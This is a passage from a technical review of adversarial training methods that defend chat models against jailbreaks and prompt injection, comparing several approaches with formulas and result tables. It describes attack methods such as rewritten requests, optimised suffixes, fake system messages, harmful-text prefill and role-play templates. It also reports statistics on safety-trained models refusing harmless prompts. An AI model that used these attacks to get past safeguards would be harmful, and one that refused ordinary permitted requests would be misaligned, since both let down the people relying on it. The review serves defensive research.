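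The jailbreak results fit a training attack that was too weak better than one that was too narrow. The learning attacker reworded requests in ordinary language, as PAIR had done for the training data, but it had far more chances to find a version that worked. BCT had taught the models to resist typical PAIR prompts but not the strongest ones. Shah and colleagues did not train on stronger prompts, so their results don't show whether doing so would have helped BCT. ACT held up much better after training on the same prompts, so the choice of training objective can matter as much as the attack.

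A further experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests why. They replaced each defended model's chain of thought with one in which the undefended model had reasoned its way to complying. ACT versions still refused at least 98% of the time on every model, while most BCT versions often followed the harmful reasoning. With BCT, refusal seems to depend on a safe chain of thought, whereas with ACT it is determined before the reasoning begins.

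Both defences did worse against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process. Shah and colleagues trained on 500 injections of two simple types, then tested against an attacker that learned to write suffixes using tricks such as fake system messages and claims of authority. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2.5% under one set of fixed injections to 94.4% under the learning attacker for BCT, and from 0.7% to 59.3% for ACT. On Gemma, it rose from about 3% or less to at least 96% for both defences. The learning attacker both searched harder and used new kinds of injection, so the training attacks could have been too weak, too narrow or both. Some of the rise also comes from counting the best of eight attempts.

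ACT's greater robustness to jailbreaks came with a larger drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The ACT models lost between 2.7 and 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT. MMLU does not measure overrefusal, and Shah and colleagues did not test the trained models for it. Their closest test was to extract the average change that ACT makes to the activations and add it to the original Qwen3-8B. At moderate strengths, the model refused more jailbreaks and almost no harmless prompts, but at the highest strength it refused about 21% of the harmless prompts.

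## Perturbing the internal representations of chat models

Shah and colleagues attacked chat models with text and compared two ways of learning from the attacks. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) and latent adversarial training (LAT) instead perturb a model's internal vectors during training. CAT perturbs the token embeddings, and LAT perturbs the activations of a later layer. Both usually use the same perturbation strength for every prompt. Some related methods adapt to individual examples, but by changing the loss or what the model trains on.

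### Attacks on the embeddings

Each harmful training example in CAT consists of a request x, a target t (the harmful answer the attack aims for) and a refusal r. Xhonneux and colleagues always used the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that". Their attack adds a vector δ to the embedding of each token in the request and updates it repeatedly:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i + \eta\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_i}\log f_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

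Here f is the probability that the model assigns to a text, and η is the step size. Because the radius ε applies to each token separately, the total perturbation can be larger for a long request than for a short one.

After ten steps, the trainer updates the model to lower the loss

$$-w_r\log f_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\;+\;w_t\log f_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)\;-\;w_u\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

Xhonneux and colleagues call the first term the "toward" loss (toward the refusal) and the second the "away" loss (away from the harmful answer). The third term covers ordinary conversations without an attack. They weighted the terms 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. The radius, relative to the average size of the model's embeddings, was 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. For Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, the radius is 0.1 in the paper's text but 0.3 in its list of settings.

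The table shows results before and after CAT on 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless requests written in the same style. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the result for its set.

| Model | ASR of GCG | ASR of PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% to 5% | 27.5% to 15% | 100% to 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% to 5% | 40% to 40% | 97.5% to 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% to 17.5% | 90% to 77.5% | 100% to 100% |
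| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% to 5% | 0% to 0% | 97.5% to 95% |

Robustness to perturbed embeddings carried over well to GCG's suffixes but much less reliably to PAIR's rewritten requests. Training with similar settings made Phi-3-mini refuse about a third of the harmless requests, while Gemma and Mistral refused none.

### Loss thresholds

The toward loss cannot fall below zero, but the away loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the total loss by making an already unlikely harmful answer even less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the away loss tended to dominate training and that models trained too far this way stopped answering harmless requests. They saw similar problems with the toward loss.

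Their remedy is a cutoff c for each of the two losses. For a loss ℓ, the rule they describe is

$$\ell' = \begin{cases}\ell & \text{if } \ell\ge c\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,\ell & \text{if } \ell<c\end{cases}$$

Below the cutoff, the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its usual size, so the example has almost no further effect on that term. (The formula printed in the paper reverses the inequality, contradicting the paper's explanation.) The cutoffs were usually −5 for the away loss and 0.5 for the toward loss. If these losses are per-token averages, as is common, training nearly stops once the typical token has a probability below 0.7% in the harmful answer and above 61% in the refusal.

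A threshold is a per-example rule only if the trainer applies it to each example separately, and the paper does not specify whether it is applied this way. Suppose a batch contains one request with an away loss of −6 and another with −2. Applying the threshold to each request would nearly eliminate the first one's effect on training and leave the second one's unchanged. Applying it to the average of −4 would have no effect. Even a per-example threshold would not change the attack's strength or save attack steps, since the trainer computes the loss only after running the attack.

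Xhonneux and colleagues also tested a variant called CAPO, which gives each example a target instead of a cutoff. It measures how much more strongly the attacked model prefers the refusal to the harmful answer than the original model did without an attack:

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(t\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(t\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

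With β at 0.25, the loss is lowest when h is 2, where the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer are about 7.4 times the original odds. If h rises above 2, the loss pushes it back down. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO reduced the ASR of both GCG and PAIR to 0%, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless requests, even though its training data included no ordinary conversations. However, CAPO trained for 20 epochs instead of 5 and used a smaller radius, so the new loss may not explain the whole difference from CAT. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate barely changed, so the attack was necessary.

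### Attacks on later layers

LAT applies its perturbation after the model has partly processed the prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, give a general form:

$$h' = h+\lambda\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}$$

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the attack's direction and λ is the attack's strength. In this form the perturbation always has length λ, while CAT's radius only sets a maximum length.

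LAT methods differ mainly in how they choose the direction of the perturbation. The original, untargeted version didn't aim for any particular harmful answer. Targeted LAT searches for the direction that makes a chosen harmful answer most likely. ReFAT avoids the search by taking the average difference between a model's activations on harmless and harmful prompts. Moving a harmful prompt's activations along that direction makes the model represent the prompt more like a harmless one, and training teaches the model to refuse anyway.

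*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares all three on Llama 3 8B. It measures ASR on HarmBench requests and overrefusal on 130 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The adaptive attack combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive attack | Overrefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
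| None | 20.8% | 62.4% | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LAT, untargeted | 2.5% | 39.0% | 85.5% | 37.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 0.0% | 11.3% | 12.9% | 44.6% |
| ReFAT | 0.0% | 23.9% | 88.1% | 29.2% |

Targeted LAT was the most robust overall and refused harmless prompts most often. Its resistance to the adaptive attack did not carry over to a second set of requests, AdvBench, where the attack succeeded 67% of the time.

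This balance between safety and usefulness is also hard to change after training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares LAT with a method that adjusts activations while the model runs. It reports that LAT achieved higher safety on three of four models, but only at one fixed trade-off, whereas the developer could keep tuning the other method.

### Choosing the worst partial answer

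Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a clearer per-example rule, using a method that perturbs the text of the answer instead of the vectors inside the model. They start from language models' tendency to continue whatever they have begun. They let a model write part of a refusal, inserted the opening of a harmful answer, and asked the model to continue. This attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on two chat models.

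They argue that ordinary safety training leaves this weakness because it teaches the model mainly about the first few tokens. Once a refusal has begun, the model already predicts the rest well, so the later tokens provide little gradient. If the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta\|_F < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

where p is the model's distribution over the next token and C is a limit on how sensitive its raw scores are to the weights. (This ε is a probability and has nothing to do with the attack radius.) The argument is less precise than the formula suggests. The later-token probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured were around 0.5, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is simply C, which rules out almost nothing.

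Their remedy, adversarial safety alignment, works as follows for each harmful request:

1. Cut a refusal off at 32 random positions and add the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each one.
2. Score each of the 32 partial answers by how readily the current model would continue the harmful text, minus how readily it would return to refusing.
3. Train the model to refuse from the partial answer with the highest score.

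For a partial answer τ, the score is

$$\Phi(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\log p_\theta(\text{next } T \text{ harmful tokens}\mid\tau)\;-\;\max_{r\in R}\frac{1}{|r|}\log p_\theta(r\mid\tau)$$

where R contains four short refusals, such as "I'm sorry". The selection adapts to both the request and the model's current weaknesses. The number of candidates and the length of the harmful text stay fixed, so the rule changes where the attack strikes and leaves its other settings alone.

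Lyu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to compare this method with training on plain requests and with "prefill" training, which always puts the harmful text at the start of the answer. The table gives the ASR for inserted texts of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Training | Random position, 25 | Random position, 100 | Start of answer, 25 | Start of answer, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
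| Prefill | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Worst of 32 positions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on the worst position greatly reduced the success of random insertions. Against attacks at the start of the answer, it worked about as well as prefill training, except on Gemma 2 9B, where it was several points worse. The comparison cannot show whether choosing the worst position mattered, because it included no model trained on random positions. Varying the position might have produced most of the gain. Choosing positions at random would also take much less computation, since the method scores one harmful continuation and four refusals for each of 32 candidates, or 160 continuations per training example.

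The method also seemed to protect against attacks on the prompt. GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, PAIR's from 7.5% to 1.0% and TAP's from 5.5% to 1.0%. Lyu and colleagues compared these results only with the original model, so ordinary refusal training might account for some of the improvement. They did not measure overrefusal. They also counted an insertion as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase, so gibberish can count as a harmful answer.

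### Distributional adversarial training

CAT and LAT can search thoroughly around each training prompt and still miss prompts that are far from any in the training set. Hu and colleagues address this with distributional adversarial training (DAT), which combines CAT's embedding attack with a much wider range of prompts generated by LLaDA, a diffusion language model. LLaDA can predict an answer from a prompt, as an ordinary chat model does, but it can also fill in a plausible prompt for a given harmful answer.

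For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, ran them on the model they were about to train, and kept the 16 that produced the most harmful answers. DAT is therefore a per-example rule for selecting prompts, similar to selecting by harmful rate. The selection uses only the starting model, so it doesn't change as training makes some prompts easier to refuse.

DAT removes both the radius and the loss thresholds. Hu and colleagues found that removing the thresholds improved robustness. They also replaced the usual loss on ordinary conversations with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Without a radius, the number and size of the steps together limit the attack, so changing either would change its strength. On Llama 3 8B, DAT used 20 steps of size 0.1, so if it kept CAT's signed updates, no coordinate of an embedding could move by more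 than 2.

The theoretical case for the method concerns how well the generated prompts represent real ones. Suppose the robust loss never exceeds M in size, and the diffusion model's distribution of prompts differs from the true one by at most ε in total variation, averaged over harmful answers. Then the average loss under attack on the generated prompts differs from the true average by no more than

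$$2M\varepsilon$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and Hu and colleagues do not measure it for LLaDA. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the bound does not cover the data that DAT trains on.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 100 JailbreakBench requests. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of each request, while the repeated request attack samples 1,000 responses to the original. The diffusion attack tries 1,024 generated prompts. In the worst-case column, a request counts as broken if any of the five attacks succeeds. MixAT trains on a combination of text attacks and embedding attacks, with GCG as the text attack here.

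| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Diffusion | Worst case | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Targeted LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
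| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT's worst-case ASR was 36%, compared with 77% for MixAT and 88% for CAT. Almost all of this advantage comes from the diffusion attack, which generates prompts in the same way as DAT's training data, though for different requests. Judging from the table, the worst-case ASR without that attack would be between 8% and 18% for DAT, 13% and 17% for CAT, and 4% and 10% for MixAT. DAT was therefore much more robust than the other methods to the diffusion attack, but no better than MixAT against the other attacks.

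The rows also show that the two parts of DAT, a strong search around each prompt and a broad set of starting prompts, deal with different failures. Training on diffusion prompts without an embedding attack protected well against similar prompts but left the model open to best-of-N, whereas CAT was weaker against those prompts and stronger against best-of-N.

XSTest compliance fell from 66.0% to 46.4% under DAT, the same drop as under CAT. The new prompts therefore added no overrefusal on this model, but DAT did not reduce the large amount CAT already caused. On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT lowered worst-case ASR from 100% to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT, but its compliance was also lower, at 46.4% against 54.4%. DAT used 40 attack steps on Qwen2.5 14B and CAT used 20, so the prompts were not the only difference.

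### The most and least effective prompts

Hu and colleagues tested whether DAT's gains came only from more training prompts. They generated 1,000 prompts per behaviour and trained one model on the 16 most effective and another on the 16 least effective. They compared the models at equal rates of compliance with harmless requests, measuring robustness as the share of requests on which a model withstood the diffusion attack.

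| Prompts per behaviour | Robustness |
|---|---|
| 16 most effective | 78% |
| 16 least effective | 39% |
| 1 effective prompt | 46% |

A single effective prompt was better than 16 ineffective ones, so quantity alone does not explain the gains. More prompts did help when they were effective. Going from one to 16 raised robustness from 46% to 78%, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%. (The main results imply 68% robustness for DAT instead of 78%, which suggests that these experiments used somewhat different settings.)

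Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to naturalness. They argue that useful prompts are those that would plausibly come before a harmful answer in real text, and that such prompts work against many models. Consistent with this, they found that diffusion prompts made for Llama 3 8B transferred to five other models much better than GCG's suffixes did. MixAT's weakness against diffusion prompts also fits, since MixAT trained on strong attacks that look nothing like natural requests.

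The filtering experiment is better evidence for strength. Both sets of 16 came from the same diffusion model, and the filter sorted them by their effect on the model being trained. The paper describes the filter as a judge's score for the model's answer in one place and as the probability of the harmful answer in another. Neither measures how natural a prompt is. Naturalness may still have affected the result, because the generated prompts varied in linguistic quality and many of the least effective ones may have made little sense.

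Adding generated prompts and choosing effective ones both seem to improve robustness. CAT's robustness to diffusion prompts was 12% in the main results, compared with 39% for the model trained on the least effective generated prompts, so even these may have helped, perhaps by adding variety. Choosing effective prompts doubled robustness from 39% to 78%. The difference between 12% and 39% is less certain because the models had different settings.

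Two more training conditions would better separate the explanations. Training on 16 random prompts from the same 1,000 would show how much the filter improves on no selection. Training on GCG prompts that succeed as often as the selected diffusion prompts would vary naturalness while holding attack strength constant.

In the filtering experiment, raising the strength of the embedding attack did not make up for poor starting prompts. All the models could use an embedding attack with no radius, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that an unlimited embedding attack could break every model they tested. The choice of starting prompt still made a difference of 39 points.

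### Reducing overrefusal

LATPC, by Yi and colleagues, combines latent training with a correction applied while the model is in use. During training, it removes the features associated with refusal from the activations of harmful prompts, much as ReFAT does, but only in the dimensions where harmful and harmless prompts differ most consistently. The attack has the same strength for every prompt.

They also found a likely reason for overrefusal. Before training, the activations for harmless prompts that merely look harmful were close to those for plainly harmless ones. Training moved these activations into the region between those for harmless and harmful prompts, so the model treated more of the harmless prompts as harmful.

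The correction, called post-aware calibration, tries to move them back. At each layer, a linear classifier with weights w and bias b estimates the probability that a prompt only looks harmful. If the estimate is above a small threshold P₀, the method shifts the activation just far enough to reach the threshold:

$$\tilde h=h+\frac{\text{logit}(P_0)-w^{\top}h-b}{\|w\|}\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

This rule sets strength per example by giving each prompt its own shift, but it adjusts the correction, not the training attack. The table shows its effect on overrefusal and on the ASR of the adaptive attack.

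| Model | Overrefusal, original model | Overrefusal, trained | Overrefusal, trained and calibrated | ASR, trained | ASR, trained and calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% | 67.9% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Calibration reduced overrefusal by 15 to 38 percentage points but left it at least twice as high as in the original models. (For Llama, another table in the paper gives 26.2% instead of 36.2%.) The classifiers' training prompts and the separate test prompts both came from OR-Bench, so the benefit may be smaller on other kinds of harmless requests.

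The effect on safety was inconsistent. On Mistral, calibration more than doubled the ASR, which is an expected risk of making prompts look more harmless to the model. The classifiers never learned to recognise truly harmful prompts, so the correction may affect those too. The large fall in ASR on Llama is harder to explain, because the same shift should, if anything, make refusal less likely.

Chen and colleagues' target-free method reduces overrefusal during training instead. It searches for 64 directions at once, adding each to the activations at layer 10. It looks for directions whose effects at layer 20 are large, consistent across a batch of eight harmful prompts, and different from one another. To find them, it maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix whose columns are the 64 average changes. This norm is largest when the columns are long and at right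 angles to one another. In one trace, ten steps of this search raised the share of harmful outputs from 17% to 67%.

The model then learns, under these perturbations, to refuse harmful prompts and keep its original answers to harmless ones. The second requirement discourages it from treating the perturbation itself as a reason to refuse. The table gives overrefusal on OR-Bench.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
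|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.58% | 9.97% | 1.21% |
| Targeted LAT | 21.51% | 38.44% | 4.67% |
| ReFAT | 16.72% | 29.87% | 3.63% |
| DAT | 15.35% | 27.43% | 3.33% |
| Target-free | 12.48% | 19.52% | 4.15% |

Among the trained Qwen and Llama models, those trained with this method refused the fewest harmless prompts, but this was not true for Mistral. Even so, the Llama model refused about twice as many as it did before training. The method's training data included 1,000 OR-Bench prompts that were not in the test set, which could explain part of its advantage if the other methods did not train on them too.

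Robustness also improved. On Qwen, attacks that wrap a request in code scored 6.33 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 18.94 with the next best method and 23.34 on the original model. Chen and colleagues attribute this improvement to the variety of the perturbations. A model trained on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions was as robust as one trained on all 512, and both were more robust than one trained on a single targeted direction. They did not test 64 directions chosen at random, so it is unclear how much choosing dissimilar directions helped.

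The same study varied the attack strength λ on Qwen. Robustness improved sharply as λ rose from 5 to 15, then became slightly worse, while overrefusal clearly increased. The best value differs between models, since Chen and colleagues used 15 for Qwen but only 1.5 for Llama and Mistral. They used one value for all of a model's prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether some prompts needed a stronger attack and others caused overrefusal at a weaker one.

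## How short or small a training attack can be

In two papers, one written with co-authors, Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang have tried to work out how strong a training attack needs to be. One paper is about the length of an adversarial suffix, and the other is about the radius of an embedding attack. In both, they prove a result about a very simple model and then run experiments on chat models.

### The square-root rule

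Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that a model can learn to resist suffixes of length M by training on suffixes of length only on the order of √M. Their proof concerns a linear transformer, a one-layer model without the non-linear steps of a real language model. Its prompt contains N worked examples instead of text. Each example pairs a vector x of d numbers with a label y = w·x, and the model must predict the label of one more vector, the query. The weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

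The attacker appends M examples to the prompt and may move each of their vectors by up to ε. The original examples, the query and all the labels stay unchanged. Training appends the same number of examples, M_train, to every prompt.

The exact worst case is hard to analyse, so Fu and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the training loss. Given a suitable starting point and unlimited training time, the model converges to

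$$\hat y=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top}\! A\,x_{\text{query}},\qquad A=\big(\Gamma\Lambda+\varepsilon^2\psi I\big)^{-1}\Lambda,\qquad \psi=\frac{M_{\text{train}}^2\,\text{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M_{\text{train}})^2}$$

Here n counts all the examples in the prompt, Λ is the covariance of the vectors, and Γ is close to Λ when there are many examples. A longer training suffix increases ψ, which shrinks A and makes the model respond less to every example. The linear model becomes robust this way because it cannot distinguish the examples that the attacker changed from the rest. Suppose the vectors have five independent entries with variance 1, N is 100 and ε² is 5. Then A multiplies the model's estimate by 0.94 after ordinary training, 0.79 after training with 10 appended examples, and 0.26 after training with 50.

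If the attacker appends M_test examples, the average squared error is at most

$$O(d)+O\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big)+O\Big(N^2\cdot\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big)$$

where O(·) hides constant factors. This form assumes that both suffix lengths are at most of order N, that the variance of the data is bounded, and that ε is of order √d, roughly the length of a typical example vector. The last term contains the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. It therefore stays the same if the training length grows with the square root of the attack length.

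The limit on the size of each change is essential. Without it, an attacker can make a linear transformer give any chosen output by changing a single example, as Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) showed in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*.

Suppose that training on 10-token suffixes gives adequate protection against 100-token attacks. Under the rule, protecting against attacks four times as long should take training suffixes twice as long, or 20 tokens. We can't conclude from the rule that 10 tokens were enough for the 100-token attacks, because "of order √M" could mean √M or 5√M, and nobody knows the constant for a chat model. If the constant were 5, a 100-token attack would require training on 50-token suffixes.

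The guarantee also does not make the last term small. With M_train equal to √M_test, the term stops growing with the attack's length but is still of order N². Keeping it below a fixed size for any prompt length would require M_train to be of order √(N·M_test). Since N is at least of order M_test, that means training on suffixes about as long as the attack. The simplified bound is loose, though, and the linear model may do much better than it implies.

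A low bound would not show that the model was useful either. A linear model that always answered zero, the counterpart of a chat model that refuses everything, would be immune to every suffix, and its average error would be less than a quarter of the full bound before simplification.

### Suffix lengths on chat models

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The attack searched for 150 steps in training and 500 in testing. They counted an attack as successful if any of ten sampled answers was harmful. The table gives GCG's attack success rate (ASR) against a larger model, Vicuna 13B, on 100 requests.

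| Length of test suffix | No adversarial training | Trained on 5 tokens | Trained on 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 11% | 12% |
| 10 | 94% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | 99% | 30% | 11% |
| 40 | 96% | 53% | 6% |
| 80 | 96% | 67% | 6% |
| 120 | 98% | 68% | 7% |

Two entries in this table have the same √M_test / M_train, about 0.45. Training and testing on 5 tokens gives an ASR of 11%, and training on 20 tokens and testing on 80 gives 6%. If the required training length grew in proportion to the attack length, the 6% should instead be close to the 30% for training on 5 tokens and testing on 20. A square root fits better than simple proportion for this model.

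But the table doesn't specifically support a square root over other relationships. Once the training suffix reaches 20 tokens, longer attacks do no better than short ones. On Llama 3 8B trained with 30-token suffixes, the attack success rate even fell from 11% for 5-token suffixes to 1% for 120-token ones, the opposite of what the ratio predicts. Perhaps a chat model can recognise long strings of gibberish more easily than short ones, which the linear model cannot do.

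Across all 48 combinations of training and test length, the ratio's correlation with GCG's success rate was above 0.7 on each of the five smaller models. Any formula that rises with test length and falls with training length would probably correlate with the success rate too, and Fu and colleagues did not compare different exponents.

The pattern was less consistent for suffix attacks not used in training. On Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ, which finds suffixes by querying the model. Longer training suffixes could also make a model easier to break. Mistral 7B trained on 30-token suffixes was more vulnerable to BEAST at all eight test lengths than the same model trained on 20-token suffixes, with a highest ASR of 22% compared with 13%. Training on BEAST instead of GCG restored a significant correlation for both attacks on the two models that Fu and colleagues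 tried.

Shorter suffixes save some training time, but not in proportion to their length. Vicuna 7B took 10.2 hours to train with 5-token suffixes, 13.8 with 20 tokens and 20.4 with 50. The trained models' answers were rated about as good as, or better than, those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the models refused harmless requests.

### Embedding radius and the embedding matrix

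*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extends the analysis to CAT by putting an embedding matrix W in front of the linear transformer, so that each example's vector is first multiplied by W. The attacker moves these embeddings by up to ε during training, but moves the original vectors of the last M examples by up to ρ during the test. The question is whether training against the first attack helps the model resist the second, as CAT requires.

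The bound on the average error under attack is

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σ's are the singular values of W after training. A singular value measures how much the matrix stretches vectors along one direction. The proof requires embeddings with no more dimensions than the original vectors. Real models meet this condition if each token counts as a vector with one entry per word in the vocabulary, since vocabularies are larger than embeddings.

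A larger training radius lowers the bound, and so does a more even set of singular values. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, the ratio of Σσ⁴ to σ_min⁴ + ε⁴ is 82 with no training attack, 41 with ε = 1 and 4.8 with ε = 2. If both singular values are 2, the corresponding ratios are 2, 1.9 and 1. Increasing the radius therefore lowers the bound much less when the singular values are already even.

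This comparison holds W fixed, but training can change W. If every singular value grew along with ε, the larger radius would bring no benefit in the bound, because the radius matters only relative to the scale of the embeddings.

The method that follows from the bound, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on uneven singular values to CAT's loss:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

Fu and Wang tested it on six chat models with an embedding radius of 0.05. ASR here is the average over five answers to each attack prompt. Usefulness is the length-corrected rate at which a judge model preferred the chat model's answers to those of text-davinci-003.

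| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Preferred, CAT | Preferred, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
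| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

On Vicuna and Mistral, ER-CAT nearly doubled usefulness but reduced robustness. On Llama 2, it improved robustness with little loss of usefulness, and on Qwen it produced a similar but smaller gain. On Llama 3.1, usefulness fell by 16 points, while changes in robustness were small and inconsistent. The penalty increased training time by 9% to 36%.

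It's unclear how much of this the penalty caused. Fu and Wang also set the weight on the adversarial loss to 0.5 for CAT but only 0.1 for ER-CAT. A lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. The comparison lacks a control that uses plain CAT with a weight of 0.1. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen, which adds to the doubt, although Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser cancelled out much of the change. They confirmed that the penalty made the singular values more even, but only modestly.

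The bound does not account for the loss of usefulness that a bigger radius can cause. When Fu and Wang varied ε from 0 to 0.1 on Vicuna, the usefulness of the CAT models fell quickly as the radius grew. They did not test for overrefusal, so it is unknown whether the models refused more or wrote worse answers.

### Rewritten and role-play prompts

Both proofs cover an attacker who changes only the last few items in a prompt, and only by a limited amount. This describes GCG and other suffix attacks reasonably well. But PAIR rewrites the whole request, so it has no suffix length to put into the formula, and its changes have no obvious radius.

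The suffix experiments support this. Training on 5-token suffixes cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna 7B from 84% to 53%, but longer training suffixes gave no steady improvement. The rate was 42% with 20-token training and 55% with 50-token training. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 71% to 20% with 5-token training and was 26% with 50-token training. Some of the initial drop may come from the practice all the trained models had at refusing harmful requests.

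DeepInception, which places the request inside a role-play story, gave a very different result. Its success rate on Vicuna fell from 76% to 39% with 5-token training, 15% with 10 tokens and zero with 20 or more. Longer training suffixes helped here, but neither proof explains why. The attack used a ready-made template, so the result is weak evidence of how the training would work against a role-play attacker who can revise the story after each refusal.

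Training on embedding attacks, as CAT does, protected against PAIR better than training on suffixes did. PAIR got at least one harmful answer in five tries from a CAT-trained Vicuna on 14% of requests. DeepInception, a role-play template, did so on 22%, so CAT protected against it less well than suffix training did. The comparison is rough, because the suffix experiments allowed ten tries and the CAT model had lost much of its usefulness.

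Even simple rewording can defeat adversarially trained models. Hu and colleagues cite putting a request into the past tense or translating it into another language. A longer or larger attack on the original English prompt may never reach such a request.

### Fixed strength and uneven difficulty

These results weaken the case for varying suffix length during training. Training on 20-token suffixes throughout protected the tested models against GCG suffixes six times as long, so increasing the length gradually or setting it for each prompt would add little protection. Either change would also save little computation, since Vicuna's training time would fall by only about a quarter even if every prompt needed just 5 tokens instead of 20.

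The number of search steps is separate from the suffix length. Howe and colleagues' ramp increased the steps while keeping the suffix at ten tokens. The square-root rule does not account for how well the attacker searches. The chat models withstood 500-step attacks after training on 150-step ones, but Fu and colleagues did not vary the number of search steps used in training.

Adapting the embedding radius to each prompt would save no computation, because an attack with a larger radius takes the same number of gradient steps. Its only benefit would be to limit the loss of usefulness on prompts that don't need a large radius. Both bounds average over all prompts, so they can't show whether some prompts need a larger radius than others.

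A trainer can also keep the attack fixed and adapt how much each example counts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gave each attacked example in a batch a weight based on its loss L:

$$w_i\propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)$$

An example with a loss of 3 counts about seven times as much as one with a loss of 1 when λ + κ is 1, but only 1.2 times as much when λ + κ is 10. The method adjusts λ during training, while κ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. It uses the same attack, radius and number of training steps as the method it modifies.

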